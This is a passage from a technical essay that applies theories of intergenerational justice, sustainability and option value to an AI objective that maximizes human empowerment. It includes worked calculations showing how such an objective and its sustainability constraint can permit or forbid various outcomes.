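Maximin picks no saving, because its lowest number is 2 rather than 1. Picchio argues that the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome, is reasonable here. In Picchio's view, people may use maximax when they can't estimate probabilities, have a lot to gain and don't risk anything intolerable. Maximax ranks Rawls's principle above no saving, but ranks saving that never stops above both. Picchio accepts this and concludes that justice requires continual growth, which Rawls had wanted to avoid.

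Maximax also seems to favour a much worse plan, in which every generation but the last stays at 1 so that the last can be enormously rich. Picchio replies that nobody in the original position can imagine belonging to the last generation, because we don't know how many there will be. This reply would not help an AI built to Heitzig and Potham's design, because their model of the world is finite and so has a last generation. An AI that applied maximax to that model would choose the plan Picchio wants to exclude.

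### Whether saving should stop at the target

Philosophers disagree about whether a society with secure institutions may or must leave its successors more than it received. Gosseries's *Theories of intergenerational justice* sorts theories by whether they forbid, allow or require saving (leaving more than one received) and dissaving (leaving less). The table applies this classification to societies that have reached Rawls's steady state.

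| View | Leaving successors more | Leaving successors less |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | allowed | forbidden |
| Gaspart and Gosseries | forbidden, with some exceptions | forbidden, with some exceptions |
| Picchio | required | forbidden |
| Strict sufficiency view | allowed | allowed, down to the threshold |

*Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) argues against saving more than the target, even out of generosity. The difference principle supports this, because whatever a society saves beyond the target could have gone to the worst-off people now alive, who may well have less than their successors will. If the poorest living people have 7 bits and everyone later will have at least 8, an AI that holds back resources for later generations takes from those who have least. Picchio would answer that the amounts can be small and that people in the original position would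 want their predecessors to have saved that much.

On a sufficiency view, what matters is that everyone has enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls's principle can be read this way, with "enough" meaning whatever it takes to establish and preserve just institutions. On the strictest versions, justice gives nobody a claim to anything above that threshold. On others, claims above it are weaker. The main attraction of sufficiency is that it avoids the large sacrifices that can follow when an objective, like the power objective, gives extra weight to the worst-off and adds up over many generations. Small gains for later people who already have enough can't justify pushing living people below the threshold.

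Critics such as Richard Arneson object that any threshold is arbitrary. The objection is serious for an AI because it would apply the threshold literally. An AI that maximizes the number of people who reach 7 bits would raise two people from 6.9 bits to 7 rather than one person from 0 to 6.9. Sufficiency views also give little or no reason to want later people to exist. If nobody is born, nobody falls below the threshold, so an empty world would fully meet the goal of an AI that only tried to avoid shortfalls.

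A deeper objection denies that justice applies between distant generations. Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation, and we don't cooperate with people who will live in 300 years, since they can do nothing to us however much we affect them. One reply appeals to indirect reciprocity, in which people repay a benefit by passing it on to somebody else. David Gauthier adds that generations overlap, so each person deals with some who are older and some who are younger. These arguments support a duty to hand on what we received. It is much less clear that they support a duty to hand on more, and they give the first generation no reason to start. An AI designer doesn't need to settle whether the duty is one of justice, because an objective can include later people whether or not they can reciprocate.

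### A just-savings rule for an AI

To translate Rawls's principle into an empowerment objective, let $I_n$ be the individual power that generation $n$ inherits, and let $T$ be a target. A simple rule, which neither Rawls nor Heitzig and Potham propose, is

$$I_{n+1} \ge \min\big(T,\; I_n + s(I_n)\big)$$

The step $s$ comes from the savings schedule, which requires each generation to leave the next either the target or $s$ more than it inherited, whichever is lower. Suppose the target is 7 bits, the first generation inherits 4, and each generation gives up half a bit so that the next inherits half a bit more. The seventh generation then inherits 7 bits and net saving stops. No generation gives up more than half a bit, however many generations follow.

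In the earlier example of sixteen generations, the AI cut living people from 10 bits to 1 so that everyone later would have 5 bits instead of 4. If the target is 4 bits, the rule requires nothing of the living. If the target is 5, they must help raise the next generation by one bit, but a cut to 1 bit would leave them far below the target themselves. The inequality covers only what the living inherit and pass on, so a designer would have to apply the target to them as well.

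The rule also forbids lock-in if the AI checks it for every later generation it can foresee. An AI that checked only the next generation could set up a constitution that becomes permanent in 60 years. The simple rule still lets a generation that inherits 10 bits leave only 7. Rawls was stricter, and held that people in the steady state should leave at least the equivalent of what they received, which is close to Solow's later definition of sustainability.

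The target can't be only a number of bits, because Rawls cared about whether institutions are secure. People might have 7 bits only because an AI grants all their requests, and lose them when it breaks down or changes its policy. A designer could therefore calculate inherited power as if the AI were switched off, and also require working courts, elections and schools. Schmidt and Barrett report research by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggesting that inclusive economic and political institutions reinforce each other. If so, the target may be easier to maintain than to reach. But lasting institutions can also trap people, and an AI that must preserve just institutions could enforce today's version of them forever unless the target includes later people's ability to change them.

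### Why a very high $\eta$ is not the same

As $\eta$ grows, the objective approaches maximin, which gives no weight to any target, so a designer could not get the same result by making the objective extremely averse to inequality over time. The table assumes that each bit given up now adds one bit to every later generation, and that each bit gained now takes one bit from every later generation. The target is again 7 bits, and the step is half a bit.

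| Power now and later, before any transfer | After transfers, very high $\eta$ | After transfers, just-savings rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 bits | 4 and 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 |
| 10 and 8 bits | 9 and 9 | 10 and 8 |
| 10 and 6 bits | 8 and 8 | 9 and 7 |

A very high $\eta$ keeps a poor society poor and makes a fortunate generation give up power even when its successors have enough.

At moderate values of $\eta$, a society saves a constant share of its output forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives the best share for an economy whose output is proportional to its capital. Without discounting, it is $1/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the same as in the Ramsey rule. If the number of goals a person can attain is proportional to consumption, $\theta$ is again $1 + \xi\eta$. With $\xi = 1$, the society saves half of its output at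 $\eta = 1$, a tenth at $\eta = 9$ and a hundredth at $\eta = 99$. The rate is the same for a society with 4 bits as for one with 14, whereas Rawls would ask the poor society to save little and the rich one to save nothing further.

### Who sets the target, and in what units

The measure of power makes it hard to set a target in bits. Suppose a person can attain any of 64 goals, which gives 6 bits. If the designer describes each goal twice as finely, and the person can choose between the two halves, the person has 128 goals and 7 bits. Everyone in every generation gains one bit, so comparisons between generations stay the same, but people who had missed a target of 7 bits now meet it without any change in their lives. The reverse happens if all goals become equally more distant, which could push a whole generation below a fixed target.

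The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several units for a threshold of what later generations are owed. Preferences are hard to use because we can't predict what later people will want, and income is an unreliable guide to how well people live. Basic needs and central capabilities are more stable, since people in any century need food and health even if the means of getting them change. An empowerment target could similarly name particular abilities, such as leaving a job, moving elsewhere and changing the law. But somebody would have to choose those abilities, so the AI would no longer be neutral between goals.

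The designer must also decide whose power has to reach the target. The average can reach it even if only the best-off gain. But if every individual has to reach it, the society never leaves the accumulation stage, because infants and very ill people will always fall short. Rawls mostly assumed a constant population, so his principle doesn't settle whether a society may reach the target by having fewer children.

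Rawls never specified the savings rates or the exact point at which saving may stop. His original position suggests a way to look for them, which is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know when they would live. But an AI that worked out their answer would in effect be choosing the savings target itself. Living people could choose the target instead, but they have an interest in setting it low. Making their choice binding would lock it in for everyone later, while letting each generation revise it would allow any generation that finds saving inconvenient to lower the target until it no longer has to save.

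## Sustainability as preserved capacity

Unlike a just-savings target, which somebody has to choose, a sustainability rule takes what people have today as the standard and requires each generation to leave its successors able to live at least as well. Economists have studied such rules since the 1970s, and Heitzig and Potham sketch one for an AI. Their rule is one of the economists' definitions in different notation, so it has the same known faults. Unless credited to a source, the calculations below are derived from published formulas. Those about power use $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, with one representative person at each step.

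### What we owe if not any particular thing

In his 1991 lecture *Sustainability*, the economist Robert Solow proposes that we leave later people "the option or the capacity to be as well off as we are". He offers this as an alternative to the principle, from a UNESCO document, that every generation should leave water, air and soil as pure as it found them. Taken literally, that principle would forbid mining and building roads and dams. Few people would want this, and Solow doubts that he would be better off if he had found the world exactly as the Iroquois left it.

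On Solow's view, we owe the future no specific object. A society may use up its aluminium if it leaves behind some other way of doing what aluminium does. Solow relies on the fact that goods and materials can often replace one another, and on our ignorance of what people will want a century from now. We know as little about that as someone in 1880 knew about life in 1980. This ignorance is also a main reason for having an AI maximize empowerment. But Solow measures capacity by the standard of living it could support, so he must assume that later people will be much like us. Measuring individual power does not require this assumption, although it does require a list of possible goals.

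Solow allows exceptions in a second lecture, *An almost practical step toward sustainability* (1992). He accepts that people may want to preserve Yosemite or the Lincoln Memorial for its own sake, but denies that everything could be treated this way.

### Investing the proceeds

A country that pumps oil can't leave the same oil to its descendants, but it can leave them machines, buildings and other produced capital. *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (Hartwick, 1976) shows that consumption per person stays constant if an economy uses its resources efficiently and invests exactly its resource rents (what the resources earn beyond the cost of extracting them) in such capital.

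This can go on for ever in an invented economy whose yearly output is proportional to $K^{0.3}R^{0.1}$, where $K$ is its capital and $R$ is the oil it uses that year. Extraction costs nothing, the workforce is constant, and at competitive prices oil rents are a tenth of output. If output is 100 and capital starts at 300, the economy invests its oil rents of 10 a year and consumes the other 90. After 30 years its capital has doubled, and it can produce the same output with an eighth of the oil. Its oil use falls so quickly that a reserve of 15 times the first year's use never runs out. If we swap the two exponents, so that oil contributes more to output than capital does, no finite reserve is enough.

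Solow's real example is North Sea oil. In his account, Britain spent the proceeds on consumption and unemployment, while Norway tried to turn a large part of them into investment. (He admits that he doesn't know how well Norway succeeded.)

*The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen, 2002) shows that the result holds much more generally. If the total value of changes in all kinds of capital, including natural resources and knowledge, is always zero at prices that reflect true scarcity, well-being never changes. The proof also assumes that population and technology are constant. *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents* (Hartwick, 1977) shows that consumption per person stays constant with a growing population if technical progress makes capital more productive at the same rate as the population grows.

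Asheim and colleagues also warn against treating the rule as a test that a country can pass in a given year. An economy can follow it for a while and still consume more than it can sustain, and one with negative net investment may be consuming a sustainable amount. The right prices depend on what the economy will do later, so this year's figures aren't enough to judge whether its consumption is sustainable. An AI has the same difficulty judging whether a new option makes up for one it is about to close, because it has to forecast what both would be worth to everyone who comes later.

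### Inclusive wealth and what the accounts show

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Are We Consuming Too Much?*, a paper by eleven economists and ecologists, call development sustainable if the discounted sum of present and future well-being, $V$, does not fall over time. With a constant population and technology, this is equivalent to a condition on the things a society owns:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{dK_i}{dt}\;\ge\;0$$

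Here $K_i$ is the amount of asset $i$, and $p_i$ is its shadow price, the amount by which one more unit would raise $V$. If a country fells forests worth 50 at these prices and trains nurses whose skills are worth 60, it passes. Economists call the total value of the assets inclusive, comprehensive or genuine wealth.

The United Nations Environment Programme estimates countries' wealth in *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023*, and the World Bank does so in *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024*. According to the World Bank, real wealth per person grew by 21% worldwide between 1995 and 2020. It fell or hardly changed in 27 of the 151 countries covered, most of them poor.

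The total conceals very different trends. Per person, the World Bank finds that produced capital grew by 47% and human capital by about 9%, while renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests and fish, fell by more than 20%. The value of marine fish stocks per person fell by more than 45%. These losses hardly affect the total because renewable natural capital makes up only 6% of measured wealth, and human capital 60%. The index weights each asset's growth by its share of total value. At those shares, a rise of 2.3% in human capital is enough to offset a loss of a fifth of all renewable natural capital, and a rise of 26% would offset a loss of nine tenths. (In reality food would become scarce and expensive long before that, which would raise the share of farmland.)

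The accounts are a poor guide to people's control over their lives. They value human capital as the workforce's future earnings, so measured wealth would stay the same if a government made its constitution permanent and everybody kept their jobs. The accounts also leave out the atmosphere and the high seas, which nobody owns, and water, which is too hard to value.

### What can replace what

Weak sustainability is the view that only total capital matters, so more machines or skills can make up for any loss of nature. Strong sustainability requires society to preserve at least some kinds of natural capital separately. The World Bank's method assumes that assets can easily replace one another, which the Bank concedes is unlikely now that many natural resources are scarce and degraded. It has published experimental estimates that assume limited substitution, but wants more research before it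 changes the accounts. Arrow and colleagues report that ecologists similarly fear that economists overestimate how easily other assets can replace nature and therefore give its losses too little weight.

Howarth, in *Sustainability and the Fair-Sharing Principle*, defends a version of strong sustainability in which present and future people share the environment, and nobody may deplete a particular stock without compensating those who come later. The present generation may use up oil if it also develops wind and solar power that will supply the same energy. Later people must actually receive the compensation, so it isn't enough for the benefits of the oil to exceed the costs on paper. Where nobody can work out what would compensate them, society has to conserve the stock itself. Howarth's example is 5°C of warming whose effects scientists can't predict.

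Solow and Howarth disagree less than their labels suggest. Solow agrees that some natural assets have no substitute, and that we will have to keep using physical indicators for the environment because nobody can price it reliably. They differ mainly on who bears the burden of proof. Solow expects the defenders of a particular forest to show why it matters in itself, whereas Howarth expects those who want to fell it to show how they will make up for the loss. Howarth's presumption is safer for an AI when the loss is permanent, because people can still fell a forest later if preserving it was a mistake.

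### Opportunities and freedoms

Both economists define capacity in terms of how well off people will be. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in the 1990s to making people's satisfaction the goal, because later generations might learn to be satisfied with plastic trees and electronic birds. He thought we should preserve their opportunity to live what they consider good lives. MacAskill's example of citizens designed to approve of a dictatorship is similar.

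Howarth likewise argues that future people have a right to life opportunities no worse than today's. One of his reasons is that well-being is hard to predict and doesn't track material progress closely. In rich countries, life satisfaction has risen only slightly since the Second World War despite large increases in income.

Howarth draws on the economist Amartya Sen to describe opportunities without measuring well-being. Sen judges development by people's effective freedoms, which he groups into political freedoms, economic facilities, social opportunities, transparency guarantees and protective security. Howarth adds access to environmental resources, which Sen's list barely covers.

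Preserving freedoms is the idea of sustainability closest to an empowerment objective, and Heitzig and Potham name Sen's approach as the inspiration for their measure. But Howarth reads Sen's categories of freedom as distinct, each of which society should maintain or improve. Individual power combines all goals in one sum, so an AI that preserves it has no separate duty to preserve political freedom. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because compiling one is difficult and because their AI is supposed to manage with little understanding of what its options mean to people.

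### A rule against declining power

Heitzig and Potham's version of sustainability is a constraint that an AI could obey while it helps somebody with other tasks. Its purpose is to stop aggregate power from falling in the long run. An action is permissible in state $s$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big]\;\ge\;-\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The right-hand side is the score of a future in which aggregate power stays at today's level for ever. Without the minus signs, the rule says that the expected total of discounted disempowerment from the next step onwards must not exceed a limit.

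Suppose people have 3 bits today. The limit is then $0.125/0.01 = 12.5$. A plan would give them 4 bits for $n$ steps and 0 bits ever after, which adds up to

$$6.25\,(1-0.99^n)+100\times0.99^n = 6.25+93.75\times0.99^n$$

This is within the limit if $0.99^n\le 1/15$, which holds when $n$ is at least 270. If a step is a year, the rule permits an AI to double the number of goals people can attain for 270 years and leave everybody after that with no choice.

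| Power until the collapse | Fewest steps before a permitted collapse from 3 bits |
|---|---|
| 3.1 bits | 464 |
| 3.5 bits | 320 |
| 4 bits | 270 |
| 5 bits | 233 |
| Unlimited | 207 |

The last row shows how far the protection extends. No gain can justify a collapse within 206 steps, but a gain of a tenth of a bit is enough to justify one after 464 steps.

One step into the plan, people have 4 bits, and the limit falls to $0.0625/0.01=6.25$. The rest of the plan now adds up to more than 6.25 for every possible $n$, so the rule forbids it, even if the collapse is still a million steps away. By then the AI may be unable to prevent the collapse, for instance because the extra bit came from damaging an ecosystem beyond repair. In that case no action is permissible, and the rule gives the AI no guidance. If the AI can avoid the collapse only by returning people to 3 bits for good, the rule forbids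 that too, because the total is 12.5, twice the new limit.

This reversal is a known property of the economists' definition. Write $W(s)$ for $-2^{-L(s)}$. With $\rho=1$, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives

$$W(s) = -2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]$$

Multiplying their rule by $1-\gamma_r$ and rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}[W(s')]\ge W(s)$, provided $W(s)$ is calculated for the action in question. So the rule requires that discounted future well-being, with $-2^{-\eta P}$ as the measure of well-being, not be expected to fall from one step to the next. This is the criterion of Arrow and colleagues, who point out that meeting it today does not guarantee meeting it later.

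They list other limitations that also apply here. The criterion concerns the change in $V$ and ignores its level, so it allows the AI to leave everything as it is in a society already locked in at 0 bits. A path can also meet the criterion at every date and still contain periods that are worse than today. If everybody has 3 bits today, the AI is allowed to leave people without any choice for ten steps in a row, as long as everybody has 5 bits from then on.

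Because the rule averages over uncertain futures, it also permits gambles that risk permanent losses. When everyone has 3 bits, the AI may accept a 1-in-15 chance that they all drop to 0 bits for ever, starting at the next step, if they will otherwise have 4 bits for ever. Once they have 4, it may accept a 1-in-31 chance of the same loss to get them to 5, and so on. Each gamble is less risky than the last, but the total chance of ending up at 0 approaches 1 in 8.

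The AI could be required to check in advance that it will still have a permissible action at every later step. It would then reject the 270-step plan at the start. But it could raise people's power only as far as it expected to sustain the increase, so it would refuse to give anyone a temporary benefit. Solow noticed a related tension in economic policy. People who worry about the future poor should also worry about today's poor, but helping today's poor mostly means more consumption and less investment. He did not know how to resolve this in practice.

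### Growing populations

If the set of people counted depends on the state of the world, and $N$ people have $I$ bits of power each, aggregate power is $I-\log_2 N$. If the population rises permanently from 8 billion to 10 billion and everyone's power stays the same, aggregate power falls permanently by 0.32 bits. The rule therefore forbids any action that leads to this outcome. It would allow the growth only if everyone gained at least 0.32 bits, which means a quarter more attainable goals. Strictly, adding even one person breaches the rule if everyone's power stays the same. If the population will grow whatever the AI does, and nobody's power rises, the AI has no permissible action.

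Conversely, the rule would let everyone lose half their goals if the population also halved. Solow thought controlling population growth would probably be the best available policy for sustainability, but he was concerned about rapid growth in poor countries. The power rule gives an AI a reason to prevent births everywhere, even where the population is growing slowly.

A fixed list of people doesn't help, because people stay on it after they die. If it contains only people alive today, their aggregate power will normally fall as they die, whatever the AI does for them.

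The World Bank avoids the problem by tracking wealth per person. Arrow and colleagues justify this by dividing the discounted sum of everyone's well-being by the discounted sum of population sizes. Under further conditions, such as a constant rate of population growth, the criterion then requires that wealth per person not fall. If a designer divides total disempowerment in the same way, a growing population with constant individual power just meets the criterion. But the AI would again gain from the death of anyone with below-average power, as it does whenever the objective averages across people. Arrow and colleagues also mention treating the population as an asset with its own price. In Heitzig and Potham's formula that price is negative, and making it positive for people with enough power requires the neutral level that their axioms exclude.

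### Three repairs

Without the discount factor, a distant collapse no longer counts as minor. But the published inequality would then divide by zero, so a designer has to compare averages over a finite period instead. If the period is 1,000 steps and people have 3 bits today, the AI can leave them with 0 bits for up to 66 steps, at any point in the period, as long as its plan provides 4 bits in all the others. Once people have 4 bits, the standard rises as before, and the plan no longer meets it.

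The designer can instead set a floor, say 3 bits for a typical person, and require the AI to keep power at or above it at every future step. Later gains can't compensate for a breach, so the plan with the collapse fails for every $n$. A plan that gives people 4 bits for a century and 3 bits afterwards passes today and still passes a step later, because the floor doesn't change. Maximin also depends on a plan's lowest point, but it requires the AI to raise that point as far as possible.

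No AI can guarantee a floor. Even if the chance of a breach is only 0.1% at each step, and independent of earlier steps, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 37%. The designer therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable at each date, and that risk should be much smaller for breaches that people can't reverse. A fixed floor also permits a decline to the floor from any higher level. Raising the floor as people become more powerful would prevent this, but if it rose after every temporary gain, the AI would again be unable to retreat.

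Separate floors apply the idea of strong sustainability to power. The AI must keep enough options open in each of several areas, such as changing the law, earning a living and using a habitable environment, and gains in one area don't excuse a shortfall in another. Howarth's test suggests setting a floor wherever nobody can say what would make up for the loss. Each added floor makes it harder to meet them all. If the AI has a 99% chance of meeting each of 20 floors, and the risks are independent, it has only an 82% chance of meeting all of them.

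In the table, the single floor is 3 bits for a typical person, and everybody starts at or above every floor. The last column assumes that the forest has its own floor under the fourth rule.

| Rule | 4 bits for 270 steps, then 0 for ever | The same plan, one step later | A quarter more people, each with the same power | A forest lost, as many other goals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham's rule | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
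| No discounting, 1,000 steps | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| One floor at every date | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Separate floors at every date | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

### What a total in bits can hide

A person can attain 1,024 goals, 64 of which require a certain forest. If the forest disappears, the person's power falls from 10 bits to 9.91. If the AI then adds 64 television channels that the person can choose to watch, the total returns to 10 bits, which satisfies every rule based only on total power.

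Totals measured in money allow the same exchange, but a forest's shadow price at least reflects what the forest contributes to well-being, and it can rise as forests become rare. Heitzig and Potham's axiom of neutrality between goals rules out this kind of pricing.

The measure does respond to scarcity when choices in different areas combine freely, because another of their axioms adds up the bits from independent areas of life. If a person can choose among 8 landscapes to live in, 8 political arrangements and 16 consumer products, the total is $3+3+4=10$ bits. Reducing the political arrangements from 8 to 7 lowers the total by 0.19 bits, while going from 2 to 1 lowers it by a full bit, so the measure gives more weight to the last alternatives. But losing political alternatives can never lower the total by more than 3 bits. If the AI imposes a single political arrangement and increases the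 products from 16 to 128, the total is again $3+0+7=10$ bits.

A measure in bits allows even more substitution than the economy in the oil example. In that economy, output falls to zero if oil use does, however much capital the country has. But a person who loses all choice in one area still has one outcome there, so that area multiplies the number of combinations by 1, not 0. Inequality aversion doesn't prevent gains in one kind of choice from offsetting losses in another, because it applies between people and between moments, but not between kinds of choice.

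How the designer describes the goals makes this worse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others, and they suggest avoiding the problem by treating every state in the AI's model as a possible goal. The weights then depend on which states the model contains. For example, a model built from sales records might include thousands of products but only one forest.

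Measuring power in bits reveals some losses that measuring wealth in money does not. When a constitution becomes permanent, measured wealth may not change, but individual power falls unless other options make up for it. A designer could keep such offsets visible by following Solow's advice about the environment and using separate indicators alongside the total. An AI could report how much power, in bits, people have in law, work, health and land, so that they could see when it had offset a loss in one area with gains in another.

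## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

An AI that protects people's options still has to decide about irreversible choices whose harms and benefits nobody knows yet. Flooding a valley might destroy something later generations would have treasured, or nothing of interest. If more information is coming, waiting for it can be worth more than the immediate gain. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Economists call the value of this information quasi-option value. An AI that maximizes empowerment also tends to put off irreversible choices, but for a different reason, so it sometimes waits when it shouldn't.

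### A valley and three planners

Suppose a planner can develop a valley now or preserve it for the time being, and development is permanent. Developing it now yields 14 in this period and 10 in the next. Preserving it yields 8 in this period. In the next, the preserved valley turns out to be worth 30 with probability 0.4, perhaps because a plant in it supplies a medicine, and 0 with probability 0.6. The planner can also develop the valley then, for 10. (The numbers are illustrative and leave out discounting.)

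Developing now is worth $14+10=24$. The value of preserving the valley depends on how far ahead the planner thinks, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes three cases. A planner who sees the choice as now or never ($n$) compares development with preserving the valley for good. A planner who can postpone the decision ($p$) but expects to learn nothing will pick whichever use is better on average. A planner who expects to learn ($l$) will choose after finding out what the valley is worth.

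$$V^n(0)=8+0.4\times30=20$$

$$V^p(0)=8+\max(12,\,10)=20$$

$$V^l(0)=8+0.4\times30+0.6\times10=26$$

The zero in brackets means no development in the first period. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the first of these values. The net present value of development is then $24-20=4$, so the planner should develop. Quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it:

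$$QOV=V^l(0)-V^p(0)=6$$

Traeger calls the remaining difference, $V^p(0)-V^n(0)$, the simple option value. It is what the planner gains from being able to develop later even if no information arrives, and here it is 0. Traeger proves that the planner should act now only if

$$NPV>QOV+SOV$$

Since 4 is less than 6, the planner should wait, and is 2 better off for doing so.

The simple option value is easy to forget, but it can change the decision. The table varies the probability that the valley is valuable.

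| Probability that the valley is worth 30 | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | develop |
| 31% | 6.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 | preserve |
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | preserve |
| 60% | −2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | preserve |

At 31%, net present value exceeds quasi-option value, so a planner who compared only those two would wrongly develop the valley. Net present value overstates the gain from developing now because it compares developing now with never developing.

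Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. It can be large even when preservation seems unlikely to be the better choice. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly hypothetical case about a wild perennial relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assume only a 25% chance that preserving its habitat brings any benefit. Expected future benefits are \$0.76 billion from preservation and \$3.11 billion from development, yet the option value is \$0.33 billion. Developing the land now is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than \$0.33 billion.

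### Other quantities with similar names

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea in 1994 for firms that can delay an investment. Their option value is the best a planner can do when able to wait and learn before choosing, minus the best the planner can do when the choice is now or never. For the valley, it is $26-24=2$.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this is the same as quasi-option value. The proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the shared terms, which works only if postponing is the best choice both with and without learning. In the valley, a planner who expects to learn nothing would develop at once, so the terms don't cancel, and the two values are 2 and 6. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with clarifying that the two differ.

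The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, adds to the confusion by using the term quasi-option value for the smaller amount, the 2. A planner should compare the 6 with the net present value of 4. The 2 already has the 4 subtracted from it, so a planner who compared it with the 4 would count the benefits of development twice and wrongly develop.

An older concept, also called option value, is the largest sum a person would pay now to keep something available, minus the benefit the person can expect from it. It doesn't involve learning. The two amounts differ if the person is risk-averse, and either can be larger. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of income, and there is an even chance that the person will care about the valley. If losing it would then be like losing 64 from an income of 100, the person would pay up to 36 to keep it, which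 is 4 more than the expected loss of 32, because the payment works like insurance. If having the valley would instead be like gaining 64 on top of an income of 64, the person would pay only 28 for an expected gain of 32, because paying would be like buying a lottery ticket. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, and the planner in the valley example is not risk-averse.

### When waiting doesn't pay

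Waiting has no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter points out. In the valley example, the planner should wait only if the chance of learning the valley's value before the next period exceeds two thirds. If research is certain to produce an answer but the answer may be wrong, it must be right at least 86% of the time to justify waiting. An AI that recommends delay so that people can learn more should therefore be able to state what they will learn and by when.

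Waiting to learn also works only if the information arrives without anyone having to act. Fisher and Hanemann assume that research into the plant's properties doesn't depend on developing its habitat, which is reasonable for maize. But people may have to use a new voting system to find out whether it works. An AI that blocked every trial to keep options open would also block the learning that makes those options valuable. It could avoid this problem by allowing trials that people can reverse.

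Sometimes doing nothing causes the permanent loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider lakes that fill with algae as sewage and fertilizer flow in. The trout may never come back after the pollution stops, because another fish has taken their place. The possibility of learning then usually favours cleaning up early. They show that, in general, the correction for learning is the value of later information if one acts now minus its value if one doesn't, which can be positive or negative.

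It can be negative because protection may itself be irreversible. Suppose a sea wall costs 6, which nobody can recover, and there is a 40% chance that the flood threat is real. Waiting to find out costs $0.4\,(6+x)$ on average, where $x$ is the permanent damage done before a late wall is ready, so waiting is cheaper than building now if $x$ is below 9. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where both the money spent on cutting emissions and the warming itself are hard to reverse. Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that the permanence of emissions affects today's best policy only if people might later want to reduce the stock of pollution faster than they can. An AI therefore can't assume that protecting the environment, or leaving things as they are, is the cautious choice.

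Published estimates don't settle how much quasi-option value matters in practice. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the increase was much smaller than the one from counting the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

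### Choices that are a matter of degree

The irreversibility effect is the result that the prospect of learning never makes a planner more willing to take an irreversible step. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Hanemann (1989) argues in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any share of the land.

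*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates Larry Epstein's general 1980 test for whether better information later leads a planner to use less now. Let $x$ be how much the planner uses up now, let $\pi$ be the probabilities the planner will assign to the possible states of the world after learning, and let $J(x,\pi)$ be the best the planner can then expect from later periods. If the slope of $J$ with respect to $x$ is a concave function of $\pi$, better information leads the planner to use less now, and if the slope is convex, to use more.

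Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied common utility functions, where $\theta$ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. They found that the prospect of learning makes a planner more careful today when $\theta$ is below 1 and less careful when it is above 1. Better information lets later people make better use of what they inherit. This makes each unit saved more productive, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes later people better off, which is a reason to save less. The second reason outweighs the first when $\theta$ exceeds 1.

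Heitzig and Potham's objective is always on that side, because its counterpart of $\theta$ is $1+\xi\eta$, which exceeds 1 for all permitted parameter values. Suppose, for example, that three generations share 100 units of a resource, and each unit a generation uses gives it one attainable goal. Whatever the second generation leaves to the third either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal probability. With $\xi=\eta=1$ and no discounting, the AI lets the first generation use 28.9 units if nobody will know the outcome before the second generation takes its share, and 29.7 units if somebody will. The prospect of learning therefore makes the AI save slightly less for later generations.

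Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They show that two of the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they consider the real exceptions to be special cases that probably don't matter in practice. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect does fail when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that the planner strongly prefers even outcomes over time. The power objective has this preference. The difference in the example is small, and the problem doesn't arise for all-or-nothing choices such as making a constitution permanent. But an AI with this objective won't necessarily use resources more sparingly because it expects to know more later.

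### The valley measured in bits

Leaving aside any delay, someone who inherits the undeveloped valley can choose between two outcomes and so has $\log_2 2=1$ bit of empowerment, while someone who inherits the developed valley has only one outcome and 0 bits. Channel capacity and individual power both give these values. Preserving the valley is therefore worth one bit, whatever the payoffs and probabilities in the example.

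| Version of the example | Expected gain from preserving instead of developing now | Bits gained by preserving |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody will learn anything | −4 | 1 |
| The preserved valley is certain to be worth 0 | −6 | 1 |
| The valuable valley is worth 3,000 instead of 30 | 1,190 | 1 |

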